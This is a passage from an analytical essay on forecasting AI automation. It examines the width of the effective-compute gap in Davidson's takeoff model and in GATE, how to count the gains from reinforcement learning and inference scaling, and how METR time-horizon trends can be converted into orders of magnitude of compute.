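The overshoot on cognitive work implies a higher end point if effective compute really did grow 12-fold a year after late 2024. Effective compute would now be about 1.4e29, well past the update's 20% mark of 2e28. If AI is only now reaching 20% of cognitive work, a gap of 4 OOMs puts the end point at 1.4e33. If AI is at 3%, the end point is about 2.6e34. The update's method, applied to the whole economy two years later, therefore gives an end point 1 to 2 OOMs higher than before, though still well below Davidson's 1e36.

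With growth of 1.08 OOMs a year and no help from AI, full automation would then arrive between late 2030 and late 2031. AI's contribution to research would bring the date forward, and slower growth would push it back.

Growth in training compute is likely to slow somewhat. In the simple calculation above, training reaches 2e32 effective FLOP in late 2029. After seven years of threefold annual gains from algorithms, this takes about 9e28 physical FLOP, close to the 1e29 or so at which the update's author expects energy supply to become a serious constraint. The central scenario allows for this by gradually reducing the growth of physical compute from 4-fold to 2.5-fold a year. Money may be less of a constraint, because companies can make training runs much larger without increasing their budgets. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million in a period when OpenAI was spending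 $7 billion a year on compute.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a more recent forecast with slower growth from the start. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. With threefold annual gains from algorithms, the total would be about 0.9 OOMs a year, and a 4-OOM gap would take 4.5 years to cross instead of 3.7. METR's date for almost fully automated AI research is three to four years later than the update's, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole delay to compute.

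### GATE's version of the gap

*GATE* simulates the whole economy, with investment in AI raising output and output paying for more investment. Inside it is a simple rule for turning compute into automation. Let T be the effective compute at which AI can do everything, Δ the gap in OOMs, and f₀ the share of tasks that machines can already do. Below T/10^Δ, more compute automates nothing new. Between that point and T, the automated share is

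f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀C − log₁₀T + Δ) / Δ

where C is the compute of the largest training run, with some credit for compute spent on inference. The share therefore rises in a straight line with each OOM. By default f₀ is 10%, so with a gap of 6 OOMs, each OOM automates another 15% of tasks.

Users don't set the gap in OOMs directly. They set a "FLOP gap fraction", which is the gap divided by the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and full automation. *GATE* puts the largest run at 5e25 FLOP and full automation at 10^36.5, so the initial distance is

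36.5 − 25.7 = 10.8 OOMs.

The default fraction is 0.55, which makes the gap about 5.9 OOMs. (One heading in the paper gives 0.52, or 5.6 OOMs, but the table of defaults and the supporting argument both use 0.55.)

Epoch AI calls the evidence for this number weak. The reasoning is that several studies expect AI to be able to automate a substantial amount of work within about a decade, and a decade brings about 5 OOMs of compute. Substantial automation should therefore begin at around 10^30.5 FLOP, 6 OOMs below full automation. The lower limit of the range, 0.4, comes from researchers who expect rapid gains from modest scaling. If 2 OOMs take AI from automating an insignificant share of the economy to automating half of it, 4 should take it to full automation. The upper limit, 0.8, corresponds to new automation beginning after only 2 more OOMs. In OOMs, the range is 4.3 to 8.6.

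The 5 OOMs of growth over the decade seem to cover only physical compute, while both ends of the gap are in effective compute. *GATE* elsewhere cites algorithmic progress of 0.4 OOMs a year, which would add another 4 OOMs over ten years. Automation would then begin at about 10^34.5, and the gap would be only 2 OOMs. At the 12-fold yearly growth in the 2025 update, a decade would cover the entire distance to full automation and leave no gap. The default gap of 5.9 OOMs is therefore a poor reason to think that Davidson's 4 was too low.

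The two gaps also start from different levels of automation. *GATE* starts at 10%, which includes work that ordinary computers and other machines took over long before modern AI. Epoch AI based this figure partly on the share of world output spent on computing and partly on a study of US automation between 1987 and 2017. Davidson's 20% excludes that earlier automation. *GATE* is somewhat inconsistent about its starting point, since its formula for the fraction refers to 20% automation while its automation function starts rising from f₀.

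We can reasonably convert between them in two ways. *GATE*'s curve reaches 20% of all tasks one-ninth of the way to full automation, which leaves 5.3 OOMs. If we instead count 20% of only the tasks that machines couldn't already do, the threshold is 28% of all tasks, which leaves 4.8 OOMs. Either way, the gap is about 1 OOM wider than Davidson's.

An advantage of expressing the gap as a fraction is that the gap narrows automatically when the compute needed for full automation falls, as Davidson thought it should. With full automation at 1e30, *GATE*'s default fraction gives a gap of 2.4 OOMs, and Davidson guessed 2 to 3 for that case. With full automation at the update's 2e32, the same fraction gives 3.6. The update kept the gap at 4 OOMs, which still puts the 20% mark above the systems of 2024, but only by 1.3 OOMs.

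The gap we infer from progress so far depends heavily on the compute required for full automation, which nobody has observed. Suppose AI reaches 20% of cognitive work at the end of 2026, the most optimistic reading of the evidence. With 12-fold growth since the start of 2025, the largest run in *GATE* would now be at about 10^27.9, setting aside the credit for inference. Full automation is at 10^36.5, so the gap would have to be 8.6 OOMs. On the update's scale, effective compute is now at 10^29.2 and full automation is at 10^32.3, so the gap would be only 3.1 OOMs.

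### What happens when only the gap changes

Davidson found that a wider gap makes full automation arrive earlier if the end point stays fixed. A toy calculation reproduces the effect. It starts effective compute at 1e27 and grows it by 0.4 OOMs a year up to the 20% mark, and by 1 OOM a year after that. The faster rate is based on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, which reports that AI's help with research makes crossing the gap about 2.5 times as fast.

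| Case | 20% mark | End point | Years to 20% | Years to cross | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 4 | 1e32 | 1e36 | 12.5 | 4 | 16.5 |
| Width 6, same end point | 1e30 | 1e36 | 7.5 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Width 6, same 20% mark | 1e32 | 1e38 | 12.5 | 6 | 18.5 |
| Width 4, both marks lower | 2e28 | 2e32 | 3.3 | 4 | 7.3 |

Widening the compute gap from 4 to 6 orders of magnitude, with the requirement for full automation held fixed, makes the transition from partial to full automation two years longer and full automation three years earlier. Davidson found the same proportions in the full simulation.

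If the 20% mark stays fixed instead, a wider gap delays full automation by two years. The effect of a wider gap on timelines therefore depends on whether AI has become useful sooner than expected or the last tasks have turned out to be harder. The bottom row shows the kind of change the 2025 update made to the end point. Full automation comes about nine years earlier, but getting there from the 20% mark still takes four years.

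A detailed critique of Davidson's model disputes the result for a fixed end point. The critic accepts that the result follows from the equations but doubts that it tells us much about the world, because whatever widens the gap may change other things too. If AI reaches the 20% mark early by automating isolated easy tasks, it may not speed up research very much, since people would still have to do all the parts in between. In the toy calculation, the wider gap brings full automation forward only if effective compute grows by more than 0.67 OOMs a year during the crossing, and delays it if growth is slower. The full simulation also produced a delay when the critic widened the gap to 7 OOMs, made it harder for AI's work to substitute for human research, and removed the option of using more inference compute in place of training.

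This objection seems right. Whether early AI speeds up research enough is an empirical question that the width alone can't settle.

The critic also found a quirk in the code. Users choose only the end point and the gap, and the simulation calculates the compute needed for every other level of automation from them. It places 50% automation four-sevenths of the gap below the end point, 20% a full gap below it, and 5% nine and a half sevenths below it. As a result, changing the gap also moves the levels below 20%. Suppose the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than we thought, and nothing else has changed. We raise the end point from 1e36 to 1e39 and the gap from 4 OOMs to 7, which keeps the 20% mark where it was.

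| Automation | Gap of 4 OOMs | Gap of 7 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1e36 | 1e39 |
| 50% | 5e33 | 1e35 |
| 20% | 1e32 | 1e32 |
| 10% | 1.4e31 | 3e30 |
| 5% | 4e30 | 3e29 |

In the simulation, the easiest tasks now need about ten times less compute, although the new evidence concerns only the hardest ones. Simulated investment surges once AI can automate 6% of tasks. The compute needed to reach that point falls by about 1 order of magnitude (OOM), so at 0.4 OOMs a year the surge comes 2.5 years sooner. The critic ran the simulation and found the same shift. When the critic rewrote the code so that the requirements for lower levels of automation depended only on the 20% mark, the date of the surge did not change and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

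Davidson's defence is that if tasks are bunched closely together above 20%, we should expect them to be bunched below it too. This is a reasonable default when we know nothing else, but it works badly for evidence about only one part of the range. Most evidence since 2023 is limited in this way, because it comes from tasks that AI has recently learned to do.

The critic's other example is closer to what has happened since. In it, AI reaches 20% automation at 1e32 FLOP, and a trick like chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in steps, then takes it to full automation, so the gap almost disappears. Davidson's code models this by making the easy tasks much harder, so the surge of investment comes three years later and full automation comes only a little over a year earlier. With the critic's version of the code, the timing of the surge doesn't change and full automation comes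 3.4 years earlier.

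## Effective compute after reasoning models

The critic's trick was hypothetical, but something like it arrived in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Their abilities came from reinforcement learning after the main training run and from long stretches of thinking before each answer. Neither played much part in the scaling trends behind Davidson's 4 OOMs. Davidson measures the gap in effective training compute, so we need to know how to count these gains in that unit, and whether an OOM still means what it did in 2023.

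### How the two mechanisms work

Companies train a reasoning model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it practises on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths questions and programming tasks. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the correct attempts.

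RL takes a lot of compute. The model may generate thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether its final answer was right, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction on every token. Toby Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimates that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

The other mechanism is inference compute. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, so it can break a problem into steps, check a result and go back if it finds a mistake. Each token takes compute to generate, so thinking for 30 times as long takes roughly 30 times as much compute for every question.

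RL and longer chains of thought work together, because RL teaches a model to use a long chain well. In an early reasoning model that Ord examined, RL improved performance somewhat even when the chain stayed the same length, but chains about 30 times longer improved it much more. Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that this pattern holds more widely.

### Three ways to count one gain

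Suppose a company pretrains a model with 1e25 FLOP and then uses another 1e24 FLOP for RL (these numbers are invented). When the model thinks for 30 times as long as its predecessor, it performs as well as a model pretrained with 1e26 FLOP would without reasoning. How much has effective compute grown?

If we count only the FLOP used in training, effective compute has grown by 10%, or 0.04 OOMs. If we treat RL as a better algorithm, the company got 1e26 FLOP's worth of performance from 1.1e25 FLOP. Its algorithms are then about nine times as efficient, and effective compute has grown by one OOM.

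We could also leave the training figure alone and give credit for the extra thinking. *GATE* does this with an exchange rule:

capability compute = training compute × (inference multiplier)^(1/m)

where m is between 1 and 2. If m is 2, then 100 times more inference multiplies capability compute by √100 = 10, which adds 1 OOM. If m is 1, it adds 2. Ord takes 1,000 times more inference to be worth 100 times more training, citing estimates by Jones and by Epoch AI, and that makes m 1.5. At this rate, 30 times more inference is worth 9.7 times more training.

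| Counted as | Training FLOP | Algorithm multiplier | Inference credit | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.1e25 | 1 | 1 | 1.1e25 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.1e25 | 9 | 1 | 1e26 |
| Inference compute | 1.1e25 | 1 | 9.7 | 1.1e26 |
| Both of the last two | 1.1e25 | 9 | 9.7 | 1e27 |

The bottom row mistakenly counts one improvement twice. A forecaster could easily do this by taking a yearly rate of algorithmic progress from the test scores of reasoning models, then adding credit for inference.

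Counting the gain as algorithmic progress is closest to Davidson's definition, which treats any better method as more compute. But this leaves out running costs, and AI can readily perform a task only if using it is profitable. If AI does a task for 5% of what a person would charge, a firm can use at most 20 times more inference before the saving disappears. That is worth 0.9 OOMs of training with m at 1.5, and 0.7 to 1.3 across *GATE*'s range for m. Under this profitability limit, longer thinking lowers the training requirement by about 1 OOM, the low end of the 1 to 3 that Davidson allowed for in 2023.

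*GATE* uses the same m for every task, so credit for inference lowers the start and the end of the gap by the same amount and leaves its width unchanged. If m varies between tasks, the width changes too.

Even the algorithm multiplier has no single value, because many methods help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers to illustrate how AI companies probably calculate it. A company trains a model with 3e25 FLOP in 2026 and estimates from the scaling curve of its 2025 methods that they would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match it, so the new methods are about 3 times as efficient. If the company had tried its new methods in a run of only 1e25 FLOP, the old ones might have needed 2.5e25 FLOP to match the result, which is a gain of 2.5 times.

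At small scales the gains look smaller still. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. In runs of 1e19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 44 times as efficient in six years, or a little under twofold a year. The 2025 update to Davidson's simulation assumed threefold a year. I wouldn't lower that figure on this evidence, because the runs were about a million times smaller than a leading company's and involved no RL. But the results do suggest that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better data.

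### Ord's argument that the RL gains were a one-off

When OpenAI announced o1, it published charts of the model's score on AIME, a maths competition, against inference compute and RL training compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL trend is half as steep, so climbing from 20% to 80% through RL alone should take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart for OpenAI's o3 fits this estimate, showing a rise from 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

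Ord combines this with the rate for trading inference against pretraining, and finds that one OOM of pretraining compute is worth about 1.5 OOMs of inference compute, or 3 OOMs of RL compute. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute, so getting the same gain from RL would take a million times more RL compute.

RL was still a bargain, because companies started with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, o1's RL adds 1% to the cost of pretraining and o3's adds 10%. RL compute has grown tenfold while the total bill has risen by only about 9%. Companies can't keep doing this once RL costs as much as pretraining, a point that xAI appeared to have reached with Grok 4 in July 2025. From there, ten times more RL multiplies the total by

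(1 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.5

and each further tenfold step multiplies it by nearly 10. By October 2025, in Ord's estimate, companies had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. The next millionfold increase would multiply the cost by about a million. For xAI, which trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, it would mean replacing every chip with five data centres the size of the one it already had.

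Epoch AI had predicted the same limit in *How far can reasoning models scale*, observing that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would soon catch up with total training compute, perhaps within a year, and its growth would then have to slow to the overall rate of about fourfold a year.

By Ord's exchange rate, the first millionfold increase was worth 2 orders of magnitude of effective compute, half the width of Davidson's gap, and cost almost nothing. A forecaster who measured the speed of progress during that increase and extended it to 2030 would get a date that was too early, though the width of the gap wouldn't be affected.

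The arithmetic about cost is hard to dispute, but the exchange rate is less certain. It rests mostly on one company's charts for one maths competition, and that company, OpenAI, had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts. Ord also expects the straight lines on the charts to be the middles of S-curves. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) fitted S-shaped curves to RL training, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. On such a curve, a rate taken from the steep middle overstates the returns near the top. But better RL methods would increase the gains from each FLOP, and Ord's rate can't account for them.

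### Longer thinking or larger tasks?

Ord concludes that further gains will have to come mainly from inference, so users will pay for them with every use. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects to how people measure this. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that bigger tasks naturally need more compute.

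Suppose a task costs $100 if a person does it and $5 if AI does. A newer model does a job ten times as large, worth $1,000 of human labour, using ten times as many tokens, for $50. The inference bill is ten times higher, but AI still costs 5% of what a person would. If the bill had been $500, AI would have cost 50% of what a person would and lost much of its cost advantage. Greenblatt would call only the $500 case inference scaling, because nobody can repeat that kind of gain many times before people become cheaper.

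Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the $50 kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is not a measured result, and the charts in the post use made-up data. One could test the suspicion by checking whether the cost of AI's attempts grows faster than the length of the tasks it completes.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, bases a different objection on METR's tests of how performance rises with the number of tokens. GPT-4o levels off at tasks that take a skilled person about ten minutes, however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 reaches tasks of more than two hours. GPT-5 may cost more than GPT-4o on ten-minute tasks, but no practical amount of inference lets GPT-4o catch up on two-hour tasks, so the saving from using GPT-5 there is effectively infinite.

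Lifland's comparison is a serious problem for any fixed exchange rate. In *GATE*'s formula, m would be finite for GPT-4o on short tasks and infinite on long ones. If extra thinking lowers the training compute needed for short, easy tasks but does little for long ones, it also lowers the 20% mark more than the end point and widens the gap in training compute. Tasks with checkable answers may be an exception, because a model can keep trying.

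The comparison doesn't refute Ord, though. GPT-5 has had far more RL than GPT-4o, and Ord himself says that RL made long chains of thought useful. I think Lifland is right that we should credit most of this gain to training, because a model without that training can't achieve it by using more tokens. But if the gain came from RL, Ord's limit on how much more RL companies can afford still applies.

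### Has progress slowed as the cheap gains ran out?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score and covers models from before and after the change. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. It found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until around April 2024 and about 15 a year after that. Growth in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, also sped up, by 40% in October 2024.

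In a more careful test, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. The ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks had all accelerated. Across these three, the best description was a separate straight line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, did not accelerate. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't been training for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

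The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on maths and programming, where RL works best because a computer can check the answers. Most paid work can't be checked that way. How fast AI crosses Davidson's gap depends on all cognitive tasks, so a doubling on these measures probably overstates how much the crossing has sped up.

Growth in the ECI hasn't slowed, though it might have if the RL gains that took little compute had run out in late 2025, as Ord expected. In Epoch AI's data to September 2026, reasoning models' scores rise linearly by 14 points a year, against 6 for other models. GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3 in October 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 eight months later, a rate of about 18 points a year.

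Ord could still be right about RL, because pretraining has started to improve again. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the recent rate is partly catching up, and it too will slow.

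Companies also seem to have had their boost from reasoning models at different times. In a late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If both changes came from scaling up RL, they were the same speed-up happening at two companies, and we shouldn't expect the rate of improvement to double every year. The main rival explanation for Anthropic's speed-up is that AI was helping more with research.

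Any slope is also easy to overinterpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. Ten ECI points near the top of the scale may represent more or less improvement than ten near the bottom. This matters for the gap because forecasters have begun to think in ECI points. Davidson does so in *Updates from METR report* (2026), and counts the speed-up from RL as evidence that AI progress has become easier to make.

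### More from algorithms, less from compute

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 1e26 FLOP, and that public estimates of training compute have typically been too high.

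backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that Anthropic later confirmed that the figure includes RL. That rules out the idea that these models improved through enormous amounts of RL compute. A reply there adds that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, such as the Fable series, to have used more.

*GATE* put the largest training run at 5e25 FLOP at the start of 2025. At fourfold growth a year, the largest run would have reached about 7e26 by late 2026. Most of Anthropic's models used less than a seventh of that. If their effective compute still kept up with the 12-fold yearly growth in the 2025 update, Anthropic's algorithms must have improved about eightfold a year rather than threefold.

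An outside estimate is fairly close to this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If physical compute also grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 24-fold, or 1.38 OOMs, a year. A 4-OOM gap would then take 2.9 years to cross without help from AI, compared with 3.7 years at the update's rate.

Faster algorithms don't free companies from the need for chips. They have to try out new methods, and the experiments use compute. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

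labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, while doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast. A chip shortage could therefore slow progress across the gap even if training runs stayed small.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, GPT-5 has about 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. That is 4 orders of magnitude, the same as Davidson's entire gap between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work and AI that can do all of it. If both figures used the same unit, effective compute would have grown by the full size of that gap from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to GPT-5's in August 2025.

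Hardly any of that distance came from better pretraining. The loss figures that OpenAI published put GPT-4 at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Kaplan compares later OpenAI models on the same measure and on Anthropic's version of the ECI, in figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
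|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than the others but scores lower than o1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's greater size, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training (the training after pretraining, mostly RL) and the move to reasoning models.

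OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with about ten times the compute of its predecessor. If that tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.028, the fall of about 0.008 from GPT-4 to o3 was equivalent to about 0.3 OOMs of extra compute. This estimate is rough because OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens after GPT-4, its test set is small, and Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement.

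The ECI gives a larger figure. GPT-4.5 scored 8.8 points more than GPT-4o, so if 1 OOM of pretraining adds 8.8 points, the 23.8-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 corresponds to 2.7 OOMs. Ordinary growth of 1.08 OOMs a year over the 2.4 years between those two models gives almost the same result, 2.6 OOMs. Using the sixfold figure for algorithms raises this estimate to 3.3 OOMs. Reaching 4 OOMs in that time would require effective compute to grow by 1.67 OOMs, or 46-fold, every year.

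So GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 0.3, about 2.7 or 4 OOMs apart, depending on what is counted. Davidson and the AI Futures Project agree in principle that a better training method counts as effective compute, but they differ over thinking time. Davidson's main estimate leaves out the option of using inference in place of training, while GPT-5's scores come from a model that thinks at length. Nobody has scaled up GPT-4's methods by 4 OOMs to see whether the result would match GPT-5, and on long tasks it might never match it.

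The share of work that AI can do provides another check. In the table below, each ECI point between GPT-4 and GPT-5 counts for an equal part of the 4 OOMs, and each later point counts for the same amount. The share is estimated from the best Remote Labor Index score at each date, adjusted using the earlier guesses about self-contained work and profitable successes.

| Date | ECI | OOMs above GPT-4 | Cognitive work AI could readily do |
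|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 (GPT-4) | 126.2 | 0 | Under 1% |
| Late 2025 (GPT-5) | 150.0 | 4 | 0.2% to 1.2% |
| Mid-2026 (Claude Fable 5) | 162.5 | 6.1 | 1% to 8% |
| December 2026 (trend) | 168.8 | 7.2 | 3% to 20% |

The GPT-4 figure is Davidson's upper limit based on the size of the AI market, and the last ECI value comes from Epoch AI's trend line, not a tested model. The late-2025 share is probably too low, because the first agents tested on the Remote Labor Index had small budgets and few tools. Even five times that share is at most 6%.

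In Davidson's simulation, 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute would take AI from 1% of tasks to more than half, and 6 would take it to 100%. On the AI Futures Project's scale, AI has advanced 7.2 OOMs since GPT-4 but may not have reached 20% of tasks. Either GPT-4 started far below 1%, or an OOM on this scale is smaller than one of Davidson's, and probably both are true.

If the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 2.7 of Davidson's OOMs, then one of his OOMs equals about 1.5 of the project's, and the project's 3.2 OOMs since GPT-5 equal 2.1 of his. On the optimistic guesses, AI went from about 1% to 20% of cognitive work over those 2.1 OOMs, very close to the 2 in Davidson's simulation. On the pessimistic guesses, it went from 0.2% to 3% and is still well short of 20%. Either way, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both fall below the 20% mark where the gap begins. The distance between them is therefore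 evidence about how slowly AI automates the first few per cent of tasks, but it doesn't test how wide the gap is above 20%.

Mixing the two units does affect forecasts of the crossing time. Dividing Davidson's 4 OOMs by the project's 1.67 a year gives 2.4 years. But in the project's units the gap would be about 6 OOMs wide, and

6 ÷ 1.67 = 3.6 years,

which is what Davidson's width gives when divided by 2.7 OOMs per 2.4 years.

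## Longer task horizons expressed in orders of magnitude

Since GPT-4, METR's time horizon has grown from tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes to tasks that take about a working week. If we knew how much compute it takes to lengthen the horizon tenfold, and how long a horizon full automation requires, we could calculate how many more orders of magnitude of compute are needed without guessing what share of the world's work AI can already do.

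### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

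To find out how long the tasks take, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. AI agents then try the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program scores the results. For each AI, METR fits a curve of the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and α and β are the numbers that fit that AI's results best. The 50% horizon is the length at which p is one half, and the 80% horizon is the length at which p is 0.8.

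*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. On a curve through those two points, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8, so GPT-5 would have about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task must also be one connected piece of work. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the work.

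### From minutes to a working week

When Kwa and colleagues published their paper in March 2025, the longest time horizon of any AI model was about 50 minutes and had doubled every seven months since 2019. METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the doubling time on this version is 196 days for 2019 to 2025, but 131 days since 2023.

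| Date | Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Between 5 and 66 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

The readings become much less precise from Opus 4.6 onwards because METR was running out of tasks that the models usually failed, which it needs to place the 50% point. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying of the Opus 4.6 result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR tested Mythos Preview, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now labels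 readings above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable.

Because there are so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis also have a larger effect on the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the curve-fitting that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and barely changed those of older models.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evidence, which uses new and longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the main results: models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But METR has mostly estimated the human times in the new suite instead of measuring them. This is understandable,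 because timing four people on a single one-month task would take about 670 hours, more than a quarter of all the human time that went into the 2025 paper.

Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore better supported than the claim that AI has reached a horizon of one working week.

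### From horizon to compute

If H is the current horizon and T is the target,

OOMs needed = log₁₀(T / H) ÷ slope

where the slope is the number of OOMs the horizon grows for each OOM of compute. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours. That is 73 times GPT-5's horizon, or 1.86 OOMs.

A 2025 post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, plotted METR's horizons against Epoch AI's figures for training compute. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.69, so ten times more compute went with a horizon about five times longer. The fit was mediocre, with an R² of 0.73 (1 would be perfect). A line through GPT models alone fitted better and had a slope of 0.51, but it used only four data points.

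We can get a third slope from GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are 4 OOMs of effective compute apart in the AI Futures Project's model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes. GPT-5's is 34 times longer, or 1.53 OOMs, so the slope is 1.53 ÷ 4 = 0.38. The two horizons come from different versions of METR's suite, so the second digit means little. If GPT-4's horizon were 5 minutes, the slope would be 0.36.

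This table gives the OOMs needed to reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability, taking GPT-6 Astra's working week as 40 hours.

| Basis for the slope | Slope | Compute counted | From GPT-5 | From GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models in the post | 0.69 | Physical | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Four GPT models | 0.51 | Physical | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 0.38 | Effective | 4.9 | 1.6 |

With the slope of 0.36, the last row becomes 5.2 and 1.7.

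The first two rows look more encouraging than the third mainly because they are in physical compute, while the third row, like Davidson's gap, is in effective compute. Companies improved their algorithms while they enlarged their training runs, so each physical OOM in the trend came with some algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in horizons and compute for 54%. On that split, 2.7 physical OOMs are equivalent to 5.0 effective ones, almost the same as in the third row, and 3.7 are equivalent to 6.8.

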